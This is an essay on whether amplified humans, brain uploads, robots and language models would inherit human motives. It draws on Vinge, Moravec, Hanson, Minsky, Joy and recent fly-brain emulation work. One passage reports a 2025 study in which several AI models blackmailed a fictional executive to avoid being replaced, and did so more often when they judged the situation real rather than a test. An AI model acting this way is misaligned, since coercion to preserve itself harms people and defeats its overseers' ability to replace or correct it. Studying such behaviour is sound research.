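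The audience disputed this, asking whether competitive instincts would last in minds beyond human comprehension and why practically immortal beings would need a survival instinct. These are fair questions about amplified people too, but amplified people would start with these instincts, whereas Moravec had to explain how machines would acquire them. He showed that building a machine to win at business may make it act competitively, but not that it would feel about losing as a frightened or humiliated person does. Those feelings are a large part of what makes human competition deadly.

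### Humans as their own successors

Vinge failed to show that amplification was safer, but he then described the best future anyone could ask for as one in which amplified humans become their own successors and remember their roots. People who chose to stay as they were would be treated well. They might even have the "appearance" of being masters of godlike slaves, though presumably they would not really control them.

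This is logically consistent with his doubts, since someone can think that amplification offers the best possible result and also that it could easily go very badly. Vinge begins the passage by supposing that people could tailor the singularity and attain their most extravagant hopes, so he describes the best ending without saying how likely it is. Even that ending allows for some injustice, since he expected only that memory would temper it.

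The two positions are harder to reconcile on motives. The human origins that are supposed to make the successors gentler also gave them their aggressive drives, so the hope depends on memories of being human restraining those drives. This does happen on a small scale, as when someone who knows they have a bad temper learns to leave the room. But a drive at the core of a mind operates whether or not its owner knows where it came from.

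Vinge's two positions would fit together best if the successors remembered the old drives but had removed the worst of them, though he did not propose this. It would also mean giving up part of the claim that amplified humans inherit human motives, because their safety would come from removing some of those motives. Somebody would have to decide which ones to remove, probably before the removal had made anyone more trustworthy.

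The number of successors also matters, because Vinge's hope is about humans in general, while the objection about a sinister elite is about a few individuals. If most people could be amplified at roughly the same pace, nobody would get far enough ahead to have the rest at their mercy. People who refused amplification would still depend on the goodwill of those who accepted it. The closest Vinge came to reassuring them was a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembered as I. J. Good's, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea and admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is hard to say what the powerful would gain by following it. The rule gives no particular support to amplification, since an AI could follow it and a former human could ignore it.

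In the end Vinge doubted that the question about safety would keep its meaning. He thought the amplified future fulfilled many happy dreams but also looked a lot like the worst case he had described earlier in the paper, in which human-level minds survive as working parts of larger ones and some do nothing but process signals. He concluded that the new era was too different to be judged by classical ideas of good and evil, which assume isolated, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels of communication. That may be true of the distant future, whether it begins with amplified people or with AI, but the people alive at the beginning would still have a clear interest in whether the first superhuman minds killed them.

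### Amplification as the better path, before and after 1993

The idea of amplifying human intelligence with computers was about thirty years old when Vinge wrote. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote a report on augmenting human intellect in 1962. In comments added to his essay in 2003, Vinge said he had gone back to Good's 1965 paper and found it more insightful than the famous passage he had quoted. Good had speculated that a symbiosis between humans and machines might be an interim step towards the ultraintelligent machine, and had proposed human-computer chess teams. Vinge instead contrasted amplification with AI, presenting it as an approach that might reach superhuman intelligence by itself.

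Vinge did not think amplification was the most likely path, however. In the same September 1998 exchange on the Extropians' list, he ranked the possibilities, though he called betting on the future foolish. He put first a very hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt transition, from "fine-grained" distributed systems, by which he meant networks of very many small computing devices. Second was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology as a single superorganism, which Vinge expected to arrive gently. He agreed that amplification might be slow to develop, but warned that it might be explosive once it happened.

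The ranking is consistent with the claim that amplification is easier than AI, since the possibilities Vinge named do not include an ordinary AI project. But it makes inherited motives less important in his forecast. A network of tiny devices that abruptly woke up would not be a copied or amplified person, so there would be little reason to ask whether it had kept its human drives.

In his 2003 comments, Vinge also distinguished between hard and soft takeoffs, which the 1993 paper does not do. In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman control happens within a few hundred hours. In a soft takeoff, it takes decades or perhaps more than a century. The most nightmarish hard takeoff he could think of was an arms race between two nations, with decades of espionage squeezed into the last few hours. A soft takeoff would leave time for planning and thoughtful experiments. He did not apply any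 of this to the safety of amplification, and he did not comment on his 1993 paragraph about it.

In a talk, Vinge (2005) recommended amplification as part of trying for a soft takeoff. He said that thousands of researchers were already working on it, many of whom never thought about the singularity. He argued that amplification might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, which would not necessarily slow the transition but could allow some thought and control. Together with the Internet, it might also let a great many thoughtful people follow events and give advice. These arguments all concern people's participation in the transition. Vinge called the attraction of amplification "intuitive" and did not claim to have shown that it was safe.

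Vinge then paraphrased his friend Mike Gannis under the heading "Gotchas". Gannis had made much the same case as the 1993 passage about fang and talon. He argued that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" at the back of their brains, which may be suicidal in present circumstances, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. If humans were going to turn themselves into gods, Gannis added, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted his own chest. Vinge accepted everything except that last remark, and thought any analysis of amplification should consider the danger. The joke illustrates the problem with amplifying an elite, because almost anyone could make it and each person would choose themselves.

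Vinge suggested two ways to reduce the danger. Since nobody could ban secret military research on amplification, he wanted much more encouragement for public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, because he thought humanity as a whole was already a source of greater-than-human wisdom. Neither measure would rid people of the violent motives they had inherited, but each amplified person would probably have to deal with many others of similar ability. Hanson similarly relied on shared institutions to keep the peace between uploads and ordinary people. Vinge's approach is reasonable, but its safety comes from the balance of power, so it would work about as well for any group of evenly matched minds with something to lose, including AIs.

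In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) observed that many enthusiasts saw amplification as "safe and comforting". They reasoned that if you are getting smarter yourself, you might find the singularity as easy to navigate as earlier technological revolutions. This assumes that taking part in the change makes it safe. Even if that holds for the person who is getting smarter, it doesn't show how that person will treat a neighbour who is not. Vinge replied that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it could also proceed gradually.

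The same notes paraphrase the science-fiction writer David Brin, who imagined the computer as an extra layer of brain that supplies processing power while the organic part keeps doing what humans have always been good at, namely "desire, setting goals and aims". In Brin's picture, the human part would do all the wanting, so amplified people would plainly keep human motives, including bloody-mindedness if Vinge was right about what humans are like.

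## Would a simulated brain want what its original wanted?

The argument for inherited motives assumes that copying a brain also copies what its owner wanted. But Hanson expected the first copies to be poor, Moravec thought a copied mind would need a body, and Yudkowsky doubted that unaided humans could make a faithful copy at all. Neuroscientists have since provided some evidence by mapping the connections in a fruit fly's brain and running simplified models of it on computers. These models reproduce some of the things a fly does, but they leave out most of what determines when it does them.

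### Doubts from the 1990s

Hanson thought early uploads would be likely to go mad or kill themselves if the hormonal regulation of their emotions was simulated wrongly, and that even accurate uploads would be likely to do so if they had no connection to the outside world. Isolation seemed easier to fix, since he thought even very crude fingers and eyes or ears might make an upload's life worth living and let it work as a novelist or mathematician.

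Madness and suicide are easy to notice, but a smaller error in the same hormonal system might not be. It might produce an upload that was calm, hard-working and indifferent to its own children. Hanson expected investors to pay for uploads because they would be productive, and an investor who wanted a contract lawyer would have little reason to reject this one. The market might therefore eliminate mad uploads without eliminating indifferent ones. Hanson also thought uploads might go mad in some unknown way after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, which an early test would be unlikely to predict.

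In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec worried that a human mind might need a body. He compared the mind of a person in a sensory deprivation tank to a television tuned to a channel that doesn't exist. The mind turns up the amplification to find a signal and becomes less and less selective about what it accepts as one, until the person hallucinates. He cited no experiment for this. He contrasted the human mind with a chess program, which doesn't need a body because it deals only with chess.

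Moravec imagined giving an upload a simulated body that consisted mostly of skin, muscles and sense organs. His equipment would supply sights, sounds, pressures, temperatures, smells, tastes and the weight of objects. He didn't mention an empty stomach, a racing heart or hormone levels. Such a simulated body might keep a person sane without making them hungry, frightened or in love.

Yudkowsky raised his objection in an argument on the Extropians' list in the summer of 1999. A member who wrote as den Otter wanted people to upload themselves before anyone built a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky answered that high-fidelity uploading was impossible without a transhuman observer to help, and that until one existed anybody who tried it was "a suicide volunteer". He was worried about more than the scan, since den Otter's uploads were also supposed to become far more powerful while remaining themselves.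 But in the lines den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky didn't explain which part of the job human engineers would be unable to do.

Den Otter proposed starting with animals and working up. If researchers could upload a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, he thought, they could probably upload a human. He also suggested leaving the original brain intact so that the patient could go back. Testing on animals first is a sensible way to find large errors, including some errors of feeling, such as a monkey no longer caring for its young. But a monkey can't show whether a person's sense of fairness or loyalty to a cause would survive, so somebody would eventually have to test the procedure on people. Den Otter thought that keen gamers would volunteer, while Yudkowsky asked whether he planned to grab derelicts off the street.

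### Why wanting may be harder to copy than knowing

A skill such as chess depends largely on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Motives depend on wiring too, but they depend more heavily on chemicals that change how the wiring works. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can spread beyond a single synapse and alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, act similarly over seconds to hours. Hormones carry signals through the blood from the rest of the body. The same circuit can therefore produce different behaviour depending on the chemicals around it.

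Some of the best evidence comes from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also affected one another through chemicals released outside the synapses. Other researchers have identified 461 pairings of the worm's neuropeptides with their receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that no computer model of the worm included neuropeptides.

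The usual way of mapping a brain loses much of this chemistry. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them with an electron microscope. The images show the shapes of the cells and where they meet, but very little about which transmitters, receptors and ion channels the cells contain. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue and preserves molecular labels, so this limit may not be permanent.

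Motives also include rules for how a person's wants change. People get bored with some things and attached to others. If a copy started with the right neural connections but the wrong rule for strengthening them, it would love everyone the original had loved but might never come to love anyone new, and the mistake could take years to show up.

### Hunger in a brain without a body

Hunger is a useful example because biologists understand much of how it works. Fat cells release a hormone called leptin, and more fat generally means more leptin. An empty stomach releases another hormone, ghrelin. Both act on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control appetite. A few people are born unable to make leptin. Their brains respond as if their bodies were starving, so they are ravenous from early childhood until doctors give them the hormone.

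Suppose Moravec's surgeon copies a brain perfectly and discards the body. Engineers then have to decide what signals the simulated hypothalamus will receive. If they forget leptin and leave it at zero, the upload may feel starved all the time. If they fix its appetite hormones at the levels of a person who has just had dinner, it may never want to eat again, although it remembers every good meal it had. If they simulate a stomach, body fat and regular meals, it may get hungry much as the original did. The copied neurons are identical in all three cases, so whether the owner of one of Strout's artificial bodies would still want food seems to depend partly on numbers an engineer chooses.

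Hunger is probably one of the easier motives to reproduce correctly, because researchers understand the signals behind it better than those behind friendship or grief. Many hormones do several jobs, so engineers who removed one to spare an upload from hunger might also change its mood.

Even in a fly, the state of the body affects what the animal seeks. Zanichelli and colleagues report that hungry flies often choose cooler places, while well-fed flies move towards warmth. After mating, proteins in the male's seminal fluid make the female temporarily unreceptive to other males and increase her egg production. Molecules from another animal's body can therefore change a female's motives.

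### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the causes inside the brain at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. By the same reasoning, the diary model could write movingly about missing a dead friend even if nothing inside it worked the way grief did in the diarist.

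The table lists neuron counts from the report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, alongside the maps and models that the report describes.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of connections | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | About 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling, and zigzag movement towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | Responses to moving scenery, control of eye position |
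| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Feeding and grooming responses, detection of visual motion |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Activity in pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | No behaviour; simplified runs at near-human scale to test hardware |

The most relevant result for motives is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The model has over 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The connection strengths come from the map, and the predicted transmitter determines whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. The team had to tune only the overall strength of a synapse. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons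 100 times a second drove MN9, a neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

The researchers then activated taste and touch neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies, in which they recorded neural activity, silenced some neurons, and switched others on with light. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right, which is strong evidence that much of the machinery for feeding and grooming can be recovered from the wiring.

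But feeding when sugar touches the mouth isn't the same as being hungry. A living fly that has gone without food will look for some, while the model's neurons all stay silent until someone provides an input. The model also treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons simply as neurons that excite others, and omits their wider effects. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain in which all the neurons have their ordinary background activity.

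In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had given the model a body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the claim. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. The model uses a few of these to steer the body and set its speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

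Eon Systems acknowledged that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing" from its simulated fly, and that hunger, satiety, arousal and mating all change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. The simulated visual signals had little effect on the virtual fly's behavior. The virtual fly eats because its taste neurons are active, and would presumably eat just as readily after a large meal.

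About two weeks after the announcement, Bingni Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington posted a pointed reply. In the version published that August, *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They randomly routed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The combined model walked very much like a fly, but Brunton and colleagues called it biologically meaningless and concluded that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". The journal *eLife* judged the evidence for this basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

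The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thought any random network connected in this way might make the virtual body walk. He said that without more detail, nobody could tell whether Eon's fly was better. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The article says that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon describes links chosen by hand and leg controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the criticism applies much more to the walking than to Shiu's earlier brain model, since a random network would be very unlikely to predict the effect of silencing a particular neuron in a living fly.

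The release of a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons, led people to post more demonstrations. Some posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games, and others claimed to have made it trade cryptocurrency or to have changed its sexual preferences. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these projects, found that most didn't connect sensation to movement in a full loop, and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies".

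Researchers have started to gather the data needed to simulate a body as well as a brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map should help connect simulated brains to realistic muscles and senses, though hormone levels would still have to come from other measurements. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

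### An intact intellect with altered feelings

The fly models show that a simulation can get a piece of behaviour right without the internal state that normally governs it. They don't refute the claim that copying preserves motives, since nobody has yet tried to copy all the parts on which motives depend, but they do expose a problem with the tests in Moravec's operating room. Matching each simulated layer to the living tissue is a much stricter test than checking whether a virtual fly can walk. But the patient is lying still, fully conscious and presumably fairly calm. A layer that matched perfectly in those conditions might respond differently from the original when the patient was starving, furious or holding a new baby.

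Zanichelli and colleagues leave questions about preserving personality out of their report, but they mention that some people hope brain emulation will lead to AI systems built like human minds, which might be easier to align with human values. This hope resembles the 1990s hope about uploads, and it depends heavily on the neuromodulators and bodily signals that current models mostly omit.

Some patients with damage to the front of the brain do well on intelligence tests but lose much of their concern for others. An upload with a similar fault might remember its daughter's birthday, explain why parents love their children and pass an ethics exam. It would still know its culture's values, but they might motivate it much less.

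In the 1999 exchange, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to lose feelings such as bonding, honour and love, but thought it could still be good. He called altruism "the default state of intelligence" and said that selfishness takes work. Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky was describing common sense, not altruism, and that any mind needs a little selfishness to survive. Neither man offered evidence. If Yudkowsky was right, an upload could be safe without inheriting human fellow-feeling, but that is a different argument from the one about inherited motives.

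A copying error might make an upload safer to be around than its original, for example by removing the original's jealousy or temper. But an upload would be more likely to report some errors than others. It would probably complain if it could no longer taste food, while an upload that no longer cared about other people would remember that it used to but might see no reason to ask anyone to fix it.

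## Could robots inherit human motives from human culture?

An upload starts from a particular person, even if engineers make a poor copy of the parts responsible for caring, but a robot designed from scratch has no human original. Moravec still thought of such robots as humanity's children, and he called his 1994 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. He reasoned that people pass on what they have learned as well as their genes, and that a machine could receive the learned part without the genes. If culture includes wants as well as knowledge, robots might acquire human motives without anyone copying a brain. But Moravec wrote much more about machines inheriting knowledge than motives, and he expected people to choose most of what a robot would want.

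### From genes to culture to machines

Moravec's 1989 article *After Life* opens with the history behind this idea. Human DNA holds about a billion well-chosen bits of information, which evolution found over at least three billion years by making blind changes and discarding the failures. Evolution eventually produced nervous systems that could learn by storing discoveries in the connections between cells, so a new discovery no longer required a new body. Some animals could then pass discoveries on by example, and humans did so through language. With foresight and information machinery, people now rediscover in years techniques that took biological evolution millions of years. Moravec expected machines to continue this process by designing their own successors.

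The web page *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* collects passages from *Mind Children* that help explain why Moravec welcomed this. Our genes usually survive us in our children and relatives, but much of what we have learned dies with us. Robots could carry on our cultural evolution "without us, and without the genes that built us". Moravec openly described a possible result, a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

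Moravec had held this view for about ten years by then. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he predicted that our intellectual descendants, though not our genetic ones, would inherit the universe. He thought the machines would take along everything people consider important, including the information in our minds and genes, and could rebuild a whole human community if the occasion arose. He reasoned that individuals die anyway and live on only through their children and their culture, and asked whether people shouldn't be glad to see their culture become as robust as possible.

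This doesn't show that the machines would want what people want, though it may comfort anyone who cares about the survival of knowledge. A computer can store the genes that make people hungry without being hungry. The gap between storing a motive and having it is even wider in the far future that Moravec (1995) imagined in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*. Vast minds, "our ethereal grandchildren", spread through space and absorb the Earth and everyone on it. They keep people as simulations and replay human history many times, sometimes faithfully and sometimes as fiction. Human motives would survive there much as a murderer's jealousy survives in the mind of a novelist, who can understand it without sharing it. Moravec thought that even rare moments of interest in the human past would keep the replays going, but he didn't explain why such minds would be interested.

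Moravec expected robots to inherit mostly abilities. He thought roboticists would rebuild human skills at seeing and moving by roughly following the path of animal evolution, and that reasoning would come from AI research. Robots would also inherit knowledge and institutions, such as property, contracts and company law.

Moravec's robots have human skills and obey human law, but his economics suggests they would not inherit the human appetite for consumption. In the 1994 talk, he worried that automated industries would fill warehouses with goods nobody could afford, because "efficient, no-nonsense robots will not engage in frivolous consumption". Uploads might ease this problem, since they could still want wine and a house with a garden. In the long run, Moravec expected competition among the machines to shape their character.

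### Four generations of designed motives

In the 1994 talk, Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, beginning in 2000. The first would run fixed programs and have no more personality than a washing machine. Motives would appear in the second generation, whose programs would let a robot try each step of a task in several ways. Separate programs, which Moravec called conditioning modules, would make its recent actions more or less desirable. One module might discourage whatever led to a collision, and another might reward jobs finished unusually fast. In Moravec's account, these modules define the robot's likes and dislikes.

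The 1989 article explains how this might work. Any part of the robot can send a message that reports success or trouble. The robot keeps a statistical catalogue of the conditions that came before each message, including the time, the place and what it was doing. When similar conditions return, a recogniser sends a weaker message of the same kind. These weaker messages are catalogued too, so the robot gradually learns to avoid the earlier steps that lead to trouble. Moravec saw that if the messages don't weaken enough as the chain gets longer, trouble can grow into a crippling phobia and success into an addiction. An owner could train the robot by saying "good" and "bad", but only because a module turns those words into success and trouble messages.

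*The Age of Robots* adds that the modules would interact with one another, with the robot's other programs and with its surroundings in ways too complex to predict. Manufacturers would first have to test sets of modules in computer simulations, because some sets would make real robots damage themselves or endanger the testers. People can therefore design a motive without understanding what it will do. An engineer who rewards speed and punishes collisions might get a robot that works well, or one that avoids any room with people in it. Moravec expected that a conditioning system might eventually block an entire application program that kept giving bad results.

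Moravec's third-generation robots would simulate the world around them, practise tasks in the simulation and copy a job after watching someone do it. This is probably the closest his robots come to learning culture as a child does. A robot would learn how to cook by watching someone, but its conditioning modules would still determine whether it liked cooking.

Moravec suggested in 1989 that a module could also make such a robot kind. The robot would model the mental states of people near it, and the module would send a trouble message whenever the model showed distress. The robot would then learn to avoid actions that upset people. This resembles empathy, but an engineer has to build it in, and a manufacturer could just as easily leave it out. The module might also fail to make the robot kind, because the robot could stop the messages by avoiding unhappy people, as some humans do.

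In the fourth generation, a person would state a purpose and the robot would turn it into a detailed program. The purpose could be as broad as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". A person who wants to earn a living usually wants food, comfort and perhaps the respect of the neighbours, but the instruction includes none of these, and the robot could carry it out perfectly without wanting them.

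Moravec expected that by about 2050 whole companies would run without staff in a similar way. Very powerful modules would do the planning, while much simpler ones would determine which outcomes were desirable. He proposed building the law into the simpler modules, perhaps all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions and weightings to settle conflicts between them. Such a company would not want to cheat. It might still find creative interpretations of the laws, so people would have to tune it for a while to make it follow their spirit. "Police" clauses would lead law-abiding companies to act together against any that went wrong.

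This is cultural inheritance in a straightforward sense, since people wrote the laws. But the companies would inherit the rules without the motives of the people who made or usually obey them. Humans follow the law out of fear, habit and conscience, and often because they want their neighbours to think well of them. Moravec's companies would simply want to obey the law, and he thought they would be happy to die for it, as very few humans would be.

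### Servants that enjoy serving

Moravec expected voters to keep even vastly superior robots in bondage and deny them the vote. He thought voters should have few qualms about this, because engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving. If robots simply inherited human motives, they would resist servitude and need guarding, just as people would.

Moravec's examples from nature were the worker castes of social insects and "self-sacrificing mothers of all species". But a human mother's devotion comes with many other motives. She gets tired, wants friends of her own and may resent being taken for granted. Her devotion is also mostly to her own children. Moravec's engineers would copy only the devotion and direct it towards customers, but nobody could edit an upload that selectively, at least at first.

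Moravec's plan also works only if robots don't readily pick up wants from human culture. Our culture includes slave revolts, strikes and declarations of independence. If robots absorbed motives from it as readily as skills, some might absorb the wish to be free, which would compete with the contentment their makers had designed. Moravec doesn't seem to have considered this in his discussion of servitude, perhaps because he thought of culture mainly as know-how. Either robots get human motives from culture, in which case they may not be such willing servants, or their makers firmly control what they want, in which case inheritance doesn't explain much about their motives.

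### Minsky's mind-children

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, took up Moravec's phrase that same year in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). He answered the title question with "Yes, but they will be our children", and he didn't think it made much sense to talk about "us" and "them".

Much of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* is about people replacing parts of themselves. They begin with worn-out organs, then attach accessories to each region of the brain as researchers learn how it works, and finally replace the whole brain. In the summary published with the essay in Scientific American, the answer to the title question is also yes, "as we engineer replacement bodies and brains using nanotechnology". These heirs would be former humans, so the case that they would keep human motives is about as strong as it is for any gradual upload.

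But Minsky also discussed new minds that people would build, which wouldn't have to start out knowing as little as a baby does. He asked what these mind-children should know, how many of them people should make and who should decide their attributes. The last question implies that someone has to choose those attributes. Calling both kinds of mind "children" makes the built ones sound as though they would resemble us in the way that minds converted from humans might.

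Minsky thought people could now design systems through "unnatural selection", which can follow explicit plans and pass on acquired characteristics. Whatever a machine had learned could be copied directly to its successor, while a mother who has learned patience can't pass it on through her genes. In principle, this would make machines better than people at cultural inheritance. It could work for values as well as skills, and it would preserve bad values as faithfully as good ones.

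Another problem is whose values the machines would inherit. When Minsky tried his ideas on several groups, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether living for five hundred years would be boring and what they would do if they outlived their friends. His scientist friends mostly had no such worries, because they had enough unsolved problems to occupy them for many centuries. Minsky sided with the scientists and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. If the builders of mind-children passed on their own values, the machines might inherit a great deal of scientific curiosity but very little of what most of the audience cared about.

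Minsky ended by saying that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that our job is to see that their work doesn't end in meaningless waste. This may be a reason for people to build successors, but it doesn't give those successors any reason to care about people.

### Joy's objection and the family metaphor

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. His *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) described his unease after the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in 1998 that humans would become robots or merge with them. Joy asked how likely it was that people downloaded into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He thought it far more likely that a robot's existence would not be like a human one in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

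Joy was discussing Kurzweil and Moravec, and his remark is about people transferred into machines. He wasn't replying directly to Minsky or judging robots that engineers build from scratch. If he was right, though, those robots have an even weaker claim to be our children, since they were never people. His reason is weak, because a granddaughter who emigrates and lives in a way her grandparents can't imagine is still their granddaughter, and she may have many of the same motives.

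Joy had a better argument from his own career. After years of struggling to make software reliable, he believed that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. This applies to Moravec's robots, whose good behaviour depends on people designing the conditioning modules and built-in laws correctly. Parents don't need to know how a child's conscience works to raise a decent child, because most of the machinery is already there.

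Children get some of that machinery from genes. Adopted children may be no more closely related to their parents than to strangers, yet nobody doubts that they are their parents' children, so a robot's lack of family genes isn't enough to make the metaphor fail. But an adopted baby still has a human genome and is born with hunger, fear and a readiness to become attached to whoever looks after it, whereas a robot would start with whatever its makers had installed.

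Some figures in these essays suggest that this is a lot to leave out. Minsky cited Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, whose review of many memory experiments found that people never learned and retained more than about 2 bits per second for any extended period. At that rate for 12 hours a day, a person would learn about 3 billion bits in 100 years, less than a compact disc holds. Moravec's figure for DNA was a billion bits. The comparison is very crude, because Landauer's experiments tested memory for things like words and pictures, and counting bits doesn't measure how much the information matters. Still, on these figures, genes contribute a substantial share of what makes a person.

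Upbringing looks more promising, since an owner could spend years teaching a robot, but it can shape only the motives that the robot's design makes possible. In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the machines of his day to newborns that need a parent's care and constant attention. A child who hears "good" usually already wants to please the person saying it, and parents build on that wish when they teach manners or fairness. Moravec's robot, however, needs a special module before praise has any effect.

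Parents and children also have the same kind of body. A child who has been hungry, ill or frightened of the dark has some idea of what these things are like for someone else. A robot might learn about them from data on human behaviour, and it could become extremely accurate. *The Age of Robots* predicts that companies competing for customers will build detailed models of human psychology and use them to nudge people "like adults redirecting toddlers". In this comparison the robots, supposedly our children, are the adults, and they understand us because it helps them to sell things.

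Moravec's arrangements for supporting people don't rely on family feeling either. The robots would pay because voters taxed them and wrote obedience into their software, and he thought the main job of voters would be protecting these payments. He called the resulting income for everyone a pension and described it as the long, comfortable retirement of the human race, which makes the robots sound like grown children looking after their parents. In a passage from *Robot* that Joy quoted, Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could afford, much as northern mammals had displaced the marsupials of South America. He thought government coercion could prevent this, perhaps for a long while.

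### Language models and human text

Language models have revived the idea, because companies train them on vast amounts of human writing. Hanson argued in 2023 that people should see AIs as a kind of descendant, since their makers would shape them to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit human social roles. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that digital or augmented minds would inevitably succeed us. He thought people could choose whether to regard them as offspring. But he didn't think language models get goals by imitating people, because, he said, predicting the next word is not a goal about the outside world.

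*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, bears on the survival drive. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

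This looks like something a frightened and unscrupulous person might do. But the researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious way out, and in the version behind these figures they had also given the models a goal that the replacement would not share. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested. The models may have picked up something like a wish to survive from human writing, or they may have been protecting the goal they were given, or continuing the story as a human author would. We can't tell which from the blackmail rates alone.

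## Would selection among copies change what uploads want?

Uploads would not need engineers to design their motives, as robots would, but each copy would cost money to make. If some uploads copy themselves more than others, their motives will become more common, even if every upload stays as human as the person it came from. Hanson built much of *If Uploads Come First* on this idea. He thought the modern world had been changing too fast for Darwinian evolution to keep up, and that cheap copying would let evolution catch up and reshape human values again.

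### The lawyer with the lowest minimum

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and hears from somebody willing to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy would have to start from scratch, though as a trained adult who could work straight away. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. That would depend on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living.

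If wages were well above this minimum, she might agree even if the copy started life owing a loan for its brain and body. She might also like the company, or dislike the extra competition for work. These considerations set the lowest income at which she would still make a copy. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she keeps copying, and each new lawyer pushes wages down a little. Other uploads stop when wages reach their own minimums, so wages fall to about the lowest level that any capable upload in the trade will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers, many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of one upload.

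Hanson gave no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the process. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol are equally good lawyers. Ann will make copies of herself only if they can earn at least 60, Beth only if they can earn at least 30, and Carol only if they can earn at least 10. Clients spend 300 on contract law in total, whatever the price, so each lawyer earns 100 at first.

| Lawyers in the trade | Wage for each | Who would still make copies |
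|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | Ann, Beth and Carol |
| 5 | 60 | Beth and Carol |
| 10 | 30 | Carol |
| 30 | 10 | Nobody |

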